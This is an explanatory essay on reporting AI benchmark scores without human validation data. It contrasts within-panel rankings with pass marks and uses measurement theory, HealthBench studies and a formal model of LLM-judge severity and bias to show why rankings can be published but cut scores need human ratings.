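# Rankings or Pass Marks: Reporting AI Benchmarks That Lack Human Validation Data

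## Two ways to read a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what AI models do with them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to estimate how good a model is at some kind of work. In arithmetic or programming, the scoring rule can be an answer key, or a program that runs the model's code and checks the result. For other qualities, such as whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or a piece of advice is sound, people have to judge the outputs, and their judgments are slow and expensive to collect. So researchers sometimes publish a benchmark for such a quality before anyone has rated any outputs, and they then have to decide what they can claim from the scores. They can rank the models against one another. They can also make the much bigger claim that some models meet a fixed standard and others fall short of it.

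An invented benchmark makes the choice concrete. A research group wants to know how well language models hold a supportive conversation. The group writes 200 messages of the kind a distressed person might send, about a lost job, say, or a parent's death, and sends each one to six models. These six are the panel, meaning the set of models that the group tests and compares in one run. A seventh language model then reads every reply and gives it a whole number from 1 to 10. A model in this role is an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model), and the written criteria it applies are the rubric. No person has rated any of the replies. The average marks come out like this:

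| Model | Average mark |
|---|---|
| A | 8.4 |
| B | 8.1 |
| C | 7.9 |
| D | 7.2 |
| E | 6.8 |
| F | 5.9 |

The group could now write "model A scored above model B", or it could set a pass mark of 8 and write "model A passes". Both statements use model A's score of 8.4. A reader can check the first against the table, but nothing in the table explains why the pass mark is 8. Four models would pass with a mark of 7 and none with a mark of 8.5, though the order from A to F would stay the same.

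This kind of ordering is a within-panel ranking, and it does not show how good any of the six models is. The pass mark is an absolute threshold, or cut score. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines a cut score as a point on the scale where people report, interpret or act on scores at or above it differently from scores below it.

### Comparing with others, comparing with a standard

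Educational testers faced this choice decades ago. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and interpreted each trainee's score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees, the norm group. This is called a norm-referenced interpretation. It suited the armed forces, which had a limited number of places and wanted the strongest applicants, so it was enough to know that one trainee stood at the 98th percentile and another at the 30th. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article by the UCLA measurement specialist James Popham for the educators' association ASCD, recounts this history.

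By the late 1950s Glaser was working on programmed instruction, a method that took students through a subject in small steps with immediate feedback. Its practitioners kept revising the materials until almost everyone learned the content. Scores then bunched near the top, and percentiles stopped being informative, even though the teaching had worked. In 1963 Glaser proposed reading a score against a described body of knowledge or skill instead, and he called this criterion-referenced measurement. (Benchmarks run into the same bunching. If all six models averaged between 9.5 and 9.7, the research group could still print an order, but hardly anyone would learn much from it.)

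Popham illustrates the difference with a spelling test. A class has studied 250 hard words, and the test contains a representative sample of them. On a criterion-referenced reading, a pupil who spells 90 percent of the sample correctly has mastered about 90 percent of the 250 words. On a norm-referenced reading, the same pupil might be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spelled.

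The two terms therefore describe ways of reading scores, not kinds of test. Popham complains that people have confused the two since the 1970s. In his example, a school district designs a test to find out whether pupils have mastered three mathematical skills. After a few years, the district has enough past results to draw up percentile tables, and it can then read every score both ways without changing a question. Scores on the supportive-conversation benchmark's 200 messages can also be read either as a ranking or as a pass or fail, but each reading needs different evidence.

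The two readings also allow different results. Houck (2022), in *Criterion-Referenced Scoring Compares Performance to a Standard*, explains the scoring of the American Board of Radiology's exams by comparing it to a driving test, where the examiner judges whether a candidate can drive safely, regardless of how many others can. If the board sets a cut score of 72 percent before an exam, everyone who reaches it passes, whereas only about one candidate in twenty can score above the 95th percentile, however well they all do. Similarly, ties aside, a ranking of the panel's six models has a first and a last place whether all six write dreadful replies or excellent ones.

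Specialists have long disagreed about what "criterion" means, and the disagreement bears directly on the pass mark of 8. Glaser's 1963 article used the word both for a level of performance and for the domain, the described skill or body of knowledge that a test samples. Most specialists had settled on the domain by the end of the 1970s. Popham regrets that some colleagues have gone back to using the word for the level, and Houck's emphasis on passing and failing is close to the usage he objects to. Popham's meaning is more useful for benchmarks. The pupil's 90 percent means something before anyone has chosen a pass mark, because it refers to a known list of words. Model A's 8.4 refers to no such list and is not 84 percent of anything, so a group that writes "passes at 8" has set a level without describing the domain it applies to.

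A more exact rubric would help somewhat. It might reserve an 8 for replies that recognise the person's feelings and don't give unrequested advice. Someone would still have to confirm that the LLM judge gives 8s to those replies and no others, and that distressed people find them supportive. Testing bodies choose cut scores through formal procedures that rely on some form of human judgment.

Norm-referenced readings also have a weakness: they depend on the comparison group. A percentile on a national school test refers to a defined population of pupils. NCME uses the term "user norms" for statistics about test-takers who represent no well-defined population, such as everyone who happened to take a test in a certain period. A ranking of six models that a research group picked because they were popular or affordable is much closer to user norms than to a national percentile. The comparison group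 also changes fast. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls a population of models a very volatile reference point, given the pace of progress in AI. If the research group reran its benchmark in six months with three newer models, model A could drop from first place to fourth even if its replies stayed the same.

Romero and colleagues want to replace the population of models with the population of the world. They grade test questions by what each one demands of whoever answers it, which is a criterion-referenced scale, and then tie the levels to human performance. If a share *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, its level is

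$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

where *B* is a base that they estimate separately for each capability. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in a hundred gets right sits at level 2, and one that a person in a thousand gets right sits at level 3. The method starts from real human results on school and reasoning tests, and a language model then extrapolates from the people who took those tests to everyone else, so part of the human anchor is itself a model's estimate. It also needs questions with right and wrong answers. Nobody has comparable human results for the 200 messages, which leaves the research group with its panel.

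### What the score is supposed to measure

The group wanted to measure supportiveness, but it has a column of marks from a language model. Supportiveness here is the construct, the quality that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume to show up in test performance. The same idea applies to models, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if a result and a capability were the same thing.

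Reliability is the part of the problem the group can study right away. It is how closely scores repeat when someone runs the measurement again, for instance with another sample of messages or a reworded prompt for the judge. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of the scores. A benchmark can have high reliability and no validity. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its items came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included that site. The benchmark is consistently measuring memory for particular solutions.

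Psychologists have misread empathy scores in this way. Many mid-twentieth-century studies scored people's empathy by how well they predicted the questionnaire answers of someone they had observed briefly. According to a mathematical analysis that Cronbach and Meehl report, the scores depended on attributes that the test-taker brought to judging anyone. A high score was therefore no evidence that the test-taker could read a particular stranger's cues.

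The meaning of "validity" has changed, but people still use the older meaning when they talk casually about "valid benchmarks". In the first half of the twentieth century, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers thought of validity as a statistical index and a fixed property of a test. They measured it by correlating the test's scores with some other measure, which works when a trustworthy other measure exists. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where none does, and their paper combines the old view with the new one. They still discuss the degree of validity a test has, but they also state that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", which is close to the modern position of forty years later.

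Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, stated that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and not to the test. He named two main threats to validity, and both apply to the invented benchmark. First, a test may cover too little of the construct. The 200 messages elicit single replies, so they would miss a model that opens warmly but becomes repetitive or preachy ten turns later. Second, scores may also reflect something outside the construct, as they would if the LLM judge gave higher marks to longer replies regardless of content. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned Messick's view into a method in which testers write out each claim that leads from response to conclusion and check whether it is plausible.

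Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the modern definition of validity combines support for what a score means with support for how people use it. The objection has some force here, because evidence that model A really is more supportive than model F would not by itself justify putting model A on a crisis line. The philosopher of psychology Denny Borsboom holds the stricter view that a measurement is valid when the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts his definition but uses Messick's approach in practice. On all of these views, the research group should give its readers evidence about a particular claim. Calling the whole benchmark valid would not tell them which claim they could rely on.

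### Order and distance

Model A leads B by 0.3, and E leads F by 0.9. Even a reader who trusts the judge cannot conclude from these scores that the gap in supportiveness between E and F is three times as large as the gap between A and B.

The claims a score can support depend on its type of scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the operations behind them. An ordinal scale ranks things, and his example is the hardness of minerals. The numbers show which mineral is harder, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has equal steps and a zero point chosen for convenience. Differences on an interval scale are therefore meaningful but ratios are not, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Even if the judge's marks formed an interval scale, scores of 8.4 for model A and 5.9 for model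 F would not mean that A is 42 percent more supportive.

Nobody has shown that the judge's marks form an interval scale. The rubric may make a 9 better than an 8 and an 8 better than a 7, but nothing guarantees that the steps are equal. Unequal steps can change even the ranking, because the group computed it from averages. Suppose model B scores 8 on each of five messages, and model C scores 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9. B leads by 8.0 to 7.8. Now suppose the step from 8 to 9 is twice the step from 7 to 8, so a 9 should count as a 10. C's average rises to 8.2 and C leads, though the order of the individual replies has not changed. The medians remain 8 for B and 7 for C. Stevens accordingly listed the median among the statistics that suit ordinal data, and wrote that means and standard deviations strictly should not be used with such data.

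Stevens did not want to ban the practice, since it often leads to useful results, and he asked mainly for caution in the conclusions. Statisticians have disputed his scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that those who apply it have never dealt with the early criticisms and ignore later developments in data analysis. It seems reasonable to treat Stevens's categories as a warning about averages rather than a ban. A lead as wide as A's over F will probably hold under most plausible spacings of the marks, but a lead of 0.2 may not.

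Equal steps between scores would not justify a pass mark either. A thermometer has equal steps, but a gardener still has to see how orchids grow at different temperatures to learn what is warm enough for them.

### What the group can publish

Suppose the group wants to publish its table this week, without any ratings from people. It can already say that on these 200 messages, with this judge and this rubric, model A's replies received a higher average mark than model B's. Most readers will want to know whether A is the more supportive model, or whether it is good enough for people in distress to talk to. Cronbach and Meehl advised psychologists to keep an unpublished test to research use until they had established some degree of validity, and saw no justification for resting final decisions on a test before the evidence was in. Their advice counts against announcing that model A passes. It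 is less clear what it implies for the ranking, which is useful to other researchers but will also be read by journalists and buyers. How much of the ranking may the group publish now, and how should it be worded?

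## Deciding whether a benchmark needs human ratings

Whether a benchmark needs human ratings depends on what the group wants to claim about its models and what evidence could disprove that claim. Anyone can check "model A's code passes these tests" by running the code. Checking "people find model A's replies supportive" requires asking people what they think of the replies. "People who talk to model A are less distressed a month later" depends on what happens to those people, and raters could be wrong about that even if they all agreed.

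A benchmark builder can work through four questions in order:

1. What exactly will the published claim be?
2. Can a program or an answer key settle it? If so, the benchmark needs no human ratings, though someone should still check the key.
3. If not, could later events prove all the raters wrong? If they could, the construct is an outcome and ratings are only a proxy for it. If they couldn't, people's judgment defines the construct.
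4. Does the claim only compare the tested models, or does it also say that one of them is good enough? "Good enough" needs human data or outcome data. A comparison can go out without either, as long as its wording stays close to the judge and rubric that produced it.

### Code, warmth and harm

Most benchmarks use at least some mechanical scoring. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least some of the scoring, and 40.7 percent used nothing else. A mechanical score already has an absolute meaning, like the pupil's 90 percent in Popham's spelling test.

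The trouble starts when a benchmark is said to measure a broader ability than its scoring checks. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is presented by its creators as a test of informal reasoning. A program compares each final answer with the key, so nobody needs to rate the answers. But Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that GSM8K, like the coding benchmark built from a tutorial site, partly measures memory. Fixing this would require new problems rather than human ratings.

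Warmth is different because there is no fact about it beyond what people perceive. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) calls for medical AI to rely much less on opinion, but accepts that people are the ultimate arbiters of empathy, social norms and ethical alignment. The same reasoning applies to acceptability to an expert. Whether a senior chemist would accept a model's analysis is a fact about the chemist, and is separate from whether the analysis is correct.

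Kaul and Khurshid write mainly about treatment, where patient outcomes determine the right answer. One example is a published case of a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalized with pancreatitis nine times in a year. Her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis cleared up. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through the automated checks that another research team had used to validate a benchmark against official drug labels. The checks approved "ineffective" as the correct answer, because drug labels don't discuss unapproved uses. A single case is weak evidence about the drug, so Kaul and Khurshid consider "effective, with low certainty" the correct answer. The case still shows that an authoritative text can contradict what happened to a patient.

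The supportive-conversation benchmark involves both a human judgment, whether a reply feels supportive, and an outcome, whether months of such replies leave someone better off. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, people might love a model that always takes their side in family arguments, but end up lonelier.

### What each kind of human data allows

People can contribute to a benchmark by rating the models' outputs, judging where the pass mark should be, or doing the task themselves. Each contribution permits a different absolute claim.

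Ratings of outputs support claims such as "these raters found 70 percent of model A's replies supportive". OpenAI gave a figure of this type for ChatGPT for Clinicians, its chatbot for medical staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, doctors tried out 6,924 conversations in their everyday work before the launch and rated 99.6 percent of the responses safe and accurate. A hospital can interpret that number without knowing how any other model did, but it can do very little with only the product's score of 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical tasks. The 99.6 percent is still a developer's report of doctors' opinions about its own product, and it does not measure how patients fared.

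When experts set the pass mark, researchers can claim that a model meets those experts' standard. The radiology board's cut score supports a claim of this type. But if a group of therapists chose the pass mark of 8, the research group would still have to check that the LLM judge gives 8s to the replies the therapists had in mind. So when human judgment defines what a benchmark measures, a defensible pass mark also requires human ratings of outputs.

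If people have been scored on the same task, a developer can claim that a model did better or worse than those people under those conditions. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 without the clinical product around it scored 48.1, and xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. The physicians would have fallen short of a pass mark of 50, which a developer might have picked because it looks natural.

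A model can outscore doctors on a benchmark and still be unsafe. When OpenAI released the original HealthBench, it cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. And if a language model also marks the human answers, any bias it has toward long replies will lower the scores of people who write short ones.

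Human scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. Online participants answered 66.9 percent correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. Whether the seven models that beat only the first score are "better than humans" depends on the test conditions, which most benchmark papers don't report.

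### What HealthBench's physicians supplied

HealthBench still has gaps despite extensive expert involvement. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 distinct scoring criteria. The physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, and GPT-4.1 grades replies against them.

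These criteria are evidence about the construct because they record what practising doctors think a good reply should contain. That comes close to the described domain that Popham asks for, and the invented research group has nothing like it. But a list of criteria doesn't show whether the LLM judge applies them as a physician would, so OpenAI had to collect separate ratings of outputs to check this. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, covering 34 of the criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55 to 75 percent.

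That is a decent result for criteria about communication, where the physicians' view is what counts, but it proves less for criteria about medical facts. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. All three gave the same verdict in 66.2 percent of them. In the rest, at least one of the three was wrong, and the data can't show who. If the unanimous verdicts were right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66 percent, if it was wrong in every other case, to 100 percent, if it was right in all of them. The physicians' accuracy would be about 88 percent in the first scenario and about 79 percent in the second. Both extremes are implausible, but the agreement figures are compatible with either.

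Physicians also can't write a criterion for an error they don't foresee. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect scores. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to HealthBench questions, had another model insert a single medical error into each, and scored both versions with the same criteria and judge. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3 percent of their reviews, they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

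The most common result was a tie between the two versions. Farrow and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half, so 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two versions. HealthBench reached 0.599. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, although the reviewers agreed that these were serious. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe version. The originals may also have contained errors, which would blur the comparison somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain so many ties. The supportive-conversation rubric would have the same weakness. If it rewards replies that name the person's feelings and hold back advice on the problem, a kind reply that mentions in passing that it's fine to take sleeping pills with wine might lose no points.

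Finally, the criteria don't determine how many points are enough. The o3 model scored 0.60 on HealthBench, nearly double GPT-4o's 0.32. The gap is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show whether 0.60 is good enough for a patient.

### How often the data are missing

Few benchmarks are as thoroughly staffed as HealthBench. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduce visual question answering benchmarks and found no human baseline in 52 of them. About another 28 percent gave a human score but not the number of participants, and only one paper stated a time limit for participants. Because these tasks have right answers, a missing baseline doesn't affect a ranking of models. But without one, a benchmark can't support the claim that a model is "near human" or "superhuman", which is a common reason for citing such benchmarks.

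The broader review by Bean and colleagues found a lower rate, with only 32.4 percent of its 445 benchmark papers comparing models with a human baseline. Human ratings contributed to the scoring in 13.0 percent of the papers, and LLM judges in 17.1 percent. Most of the papers, 78.2 percent, defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8 percent of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Human data is more valuable when a definition is contested, because ratings at least show whose idea of harmlessness the score follows. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

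That review stops in 2024, and the use of LLM judges has grown quickly since. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 conference papers on text generation, excluding tasks whose outputs can be checked by running them or matching them to a known answer. Fewer than 1 percent of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46 percent did, slightly more than the 43 percent that used human evaluation. Just 16 percent of that year's papers compared the judge with human ratings, so roughly two thirds of those that used an LLM judge reported no such comparison.

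Medical evaluations do a little better on human ratings but much worse on outcomes. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Kaul and Khurshid searched a collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found 16 reusable treatment benchmarks that used real patient outcomes.

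Developers may have good reasons to go without human data, such as cost or the danger of the task. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers with no human baseline should explain why and give readers another point of reference. The same rule would suit benchmarks of empathy or advice.

### The case against human anchors

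Some researchers doubt that human ratings are worth collecting for qualities like these. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about emotional support, which is what the invented benchmark measures. Researchers usually validate a new measure by correlating it with human judgments, but Huang and colleagues argue that human judgments of supportive conversation are too unstable for this. They put agreement between raters at a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of about 0.45, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. They add that the disagreement partly follows raters' identity and culture, that very few human evaluations in language research replicate, and that raters favour long and fluent replies.

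In place of a human anchor they offer three "certificates", which are checks that need no human ratings:

- Reliability. LLM judges from different developers should rank the models in much the same order. Huang and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.91 for their judge set of five.
- Cross-instrument replication. A finding should reappear with judges other than the main one, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five judges converged at 0.47 to 0.63 individually and at about 0.84 when combined. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this check and the reliability check use the same judge set and so are not fully independent.
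- Historical-footprint calibration. The scores should reproduce a known ordering of models by capability, even when the judge comes from another period. Huang and colleagues brought in five OpenAI judges, the oldest about 17 months older than the main one. Their correlations ran from 0.37 to 0.62 and followed how capable each judge was, not how close it was in age. This counts against the suspicion that judges merely reward models trained at about the same time as themselves.

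The study behind these certificates covers 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months. GPT-5.5 played a distressed user and held three-turn conversations with each model, on subjects such as grief, loneliness and relationship trouble. The main judge scored each conversation twice, on scales from 1 to 10, and all the judges scored a sample of 297. In total, the judges assessed about 17,800 conversations, at a cost of around $541. The researchers wrote the first nine scales by hand. A selection procedure cut these to seven that overlapped less, and an automated search then added four.

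The most striking result is for "advice restraint", meaning that a model doesn't rush to solve the problem when the user wants to be heard. The score for it fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine original dimensions fell by only 0.32. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked, its score rose by 3.46 points. This finding is useful and required no human ratings. It is relative, because it compares models, or one model under two instructions, on one scale with one judge. But its size depends on the judge. With two judges from other developers, GPT-5's score also rose under the new instruction, but by 1.67 and 1.50 points.

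Huang and colleagues also call advice restraint a "blind spot" of all the leading models, because it averages 8.28 while safety averages 9.60. This claim is harder to accept, because the judge may mark one scale more strictly than the other. Without human data, nobody knows whether people would find a model that scores 8.28 for restraint pushy or be happy with it.

The figure of 0.45 is also less damaging to human ratings than it looks, because it seems to describe raters taken one at a time. If *r* is the correlation between two raters and their errors are independent, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

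$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.45 and five raters, this comes to 0.80. The LLM judges also gain from averaging, so it is unfair to compare their combined 0.84 with a single person's 0.45. Huang and colleagues could fairly reply that human errors are not independent, since raters from the same background tend to err together. But this applies to LLM judges too, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

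Clearer questions might also reduce some of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of HealthBench's physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. The odds were no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3 percent of the variation, so clearer questions would leave most of the disagreement in place.

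The best evidence on whether the certificates can stand in for human ratings comes from Huang and colleagues, who applied their scales to 74 real conversations between people seeking support and people giving it. The main judge agreed with three others at 0.75 to 0.85. Agreement with the human participants' ratings was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on Kendall's τ, which allows for the many tied ratings (and usually comes out lower than ρ anyway). The LLM judges were clearly responding to something in common, but it is an open question whether that was what the people in those conversations experienced as support.

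Huang and colleagues concede this, writing that the certificates are "not a replacement for a same-rubric human pilot". They sketch a pilot with at least 30 conversations and at least three annotators, one of them trained in mental health, but don't commit to running it. At the minimum size, if every annotator rated every conversation, the pilot would produce 90 sets of ratings, compared with some 17,800 judged conversations in the main study.

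After that concession, the certificates look like a good way to support a ranking when human ratings are missing, but they don't seem able to support a pass mark. If people can't agree on which replies are supportive, a pass mark for supportiveness is harder to defend, and agreement among LLM judges doesn't change that. The research group can use similar checks on its order from A to F, but it still needs human ratings to support its pass mark of 8.

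| Type of construct | Human data needed for an absolute claim | What the group may report without it |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check it (code passes tests) | None for the share of tasks solved; scores of people on the same tasks for "better than people" | The share of tasks solved, and a ranking |
| Human judgment defines it (warmth, acceptability to an expert) | Ratings of outputs, plus expert judgments of the cut score for any pass mark | A within-panel ranking that names the judge and the rubric |
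| Later outcomes define it (harm to users) | Records of what happened to users; ratings are only a proxy | A ranking on the proxy, labelled as a proxy, with no claim about safety or benefit |

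## What a ranking assumes and what a threshold assumes

A judge that marks too harshly can still put six models in the right order, but it will also fail models that deserve to pass, and the research group's table would not show this. So the group can publish its order from A to F before anyone has rated a reply, but not its pass mark of 8. A short equation shows which of the judge's errors matter for each claim.

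Let $\theta_i$ be the true quality of model $i$. For the supportive-conversation benchmark, this could be the average mark that a large number of distressed readers would give the model's replies on the same scale from 1 to 10. The LLM judge's expected score for the model, meaning the average it would settle at over a very large number of messages and runs, is

$$s_i = a + b\,\theta_i + d_i$$

The number $a$ is the judge's severity, which moves every model's score by the same amount (a stricter judge has a lower $a$). The scale, $b$, is how many marks the judge adds when true quality rises by one point. It must be above zero, or higher quality would not raise the score. The last term, $d_i$, is differential bias, the marks the judge adds or takes away for model $i$ in particular, perhaps because that model writes long replies.

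### Comparing two models

Subtracting one model's score from another's gives

$$s_i - s_j = b(\theta_i - \theta_j) + (d_i - d_j)$$

Severity cancels. If model $i$ is the better one, the judge puts it first whenever

$$b(\theta_i - \theta_j) > d_j - d_i$$

In words, the real difference, converted into the judge's marks, has to exceed any advantage that the judge gives the weaker model.

Suppose $a$ = 1.2 and $b$ = 0.8, and two models have true qualities of 6.0 and 7.0. Without differential bias, they score 6.0 and 6.8, so the order is correct even though the gap is smaller. If the judge adds 0.9 marks for the weaker model, it scores 6.9 and ranks first. If the judge adds only 0.7, it scores 6.7 and stays second.

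The group doesn't know the models' true qualities, but it can work out how much judge bias could account for each lead. Model A leads B by 0.3 marks, so A is better unless the judge favours A over B by at least 0.3. For A and F, the bias would have to be at least 2.5 marks. A reader who distrusts the ranking can ask whether a bias of that size is plausible for a particular pair. The group's averages over 200 messages also contain some chance error, which the equation leaves out.

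A judge's severity cancels out of a ranking only if the same judge scores every model. If a lenient judge scored models A to C and a strict one scored D to F, the difference between the judges would affect the ranking. For this reason, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends estimating each judge's severity separately.

The scale can also vary with the subject of the messages. Suppose half the messages are about grief and half about lost jobs. A is better than B by 1.0 on grief, and B is better than A by 1.2 on lost jobs, so B is slightly better overall. If the judge's $b$ is 0.8 for grief and 0.5 for lost jobs, A's advantage counts as 0.8 marks and B's as 0.6. A then comes out ahead because the judge gives grief more weight, even though it favours neither model.

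### Passing a fixed mark

A model reaches a cut score $c$ when $a + b\theta_i + d_i \geq c$. Its true quality must then be at least

$$\theta_i \geq \frac{c - a - d_i}{b}$$

and nothing has cancelled. Return to the judge with $a$ = 1.2 and $b$ = 0.8, and suppose that a true quality of 7 is good enough, so the group sets its cut at 7. The better model has exactly that quality but scores 6.8, and it wrongly fails. A cut of 6.8 would have been correct for this judge, but only someone who knew $a$ and $b$ could have chosen it.

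Collecting more scores from the judge doesn't help. A judge with $a$ = 0.4 and $b$ = 0.8 would give the same 6.0 and 6.8 to two models with true qualities of 7.0 and 8.0, both of which deserve to pass. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, point out the same limit in a more elaborate model of LLM judges. If you shift or stretch that model's quality scale and adjust the judge's parameters to match, the predictions stay the same.

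*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of someone with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more counts as acceptable. A judge that rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order but would accept none of them, while the human rater would accept three.

Lyu and Thompson then looked for this problem in real ratings. They compared 33 LLM judge configurations with 4,501 ratings by US workers, who had rated AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. The workers found 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable, while the judges found between 3.0 and 97.9 percent acceptable, depending on the configuration.

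Of the 33 configurations, 29 scored below the workers on average. Adding a constant could correct a judge's average, but the judge could still be wrong about what passes. One configuration, built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its scores bunched near the cut and its share of acceptable responses was 17.3 percentage points too high. The invented judge has a similar flaw. It scores a model of quality 6.0 correctly, better models too low and worse ones too high, so its errors could cancel out across a panel.

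The judges' ordering in this study was only moderately good. When a worker had rated two responses to the same task differently, 25 of the 33 judge configurations matched the worker's order at least 60 percent of the time, counting ties as half a match. The best configuration with nearly complete data reached 65.8 percent. A simple statistical model that used only word frequencies and was trained on 36,649 other worker ratings reached 64.3 percent. Some of the disagreement must come from the workers, because only one worker rated each response. Ranking models is also easier than ranking single replies, because random errors shrink when scores are averaged over many replies. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a judge's absolute scores, but it provides little evidence about how well judges rank models.

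Even the rubric's numerical scale can change the level of the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied only the scale, keeping the responses, criteria and judge fixed, then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 challenging prompts, GPT-5-mini's answers averaged 97.4 when the judge scored from 0 to 5, and 93.3 when it scored from 0 to 10. With a pass mark of 95, the same answers would pass on the first scale and fail on the second. Stronger and larger judges were generally less sensitive to such changes.

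The choice of scale mattered more on benchmarks that call for judgment, such as writing, than on those with checkable answers. Switching from a 0-to-5 scale to another moved an average of 19.9 percent of scores by more than 10 points on the judgment benchmarks, and 11.8 percent on the others. Some of the alternative scales were odd (one ran from 0.74 to 1.48), so a more sensible set would probably have produced smaller averages.

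### Yes-or-no verdicts

A benchmark can ask its judge for a verdict instead of a mark: is this reply supportive or not? True quality $\theta$ is then the share of a model's replies that really are supportive. The judge can make two kinds of error, so two numbers describe it. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of supportive replies to which it says yes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of unsupportive replies to which it says no. The share of replies that receive a yes is

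$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

The first term counts correct yeses and the second counts mistaken ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rearranges this as

$$p = (1 - q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The quantity $J$ is Youden's J, a standard summary of how good a diagnostic test is. It is 1 for a perfect judge, and 0 for one that says yes equally often to supportive and unsupportive replies. The rearranged equation has the same form as the score model, with $1 - q_0$ as the severity $a$ and $J$ as the scale $b$. If the judge has the same error rates for two models, the difference between their yes rates is

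$$\Delta p = J\,\Delta\theta$$

A judge with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7 has $J$ = 0.6. With this judge, two models with true rates of 0.60 and 0.50 appear as 0.66 and 0.60. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance, so the group would need nearly three times as many messages to detect it equally well. Fiedler asked LLM judges whether other models' reasoning on exam questions led to the correct answer, and found values of $J$ between 0.09 and 0.67. At 0.09, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to less than one.

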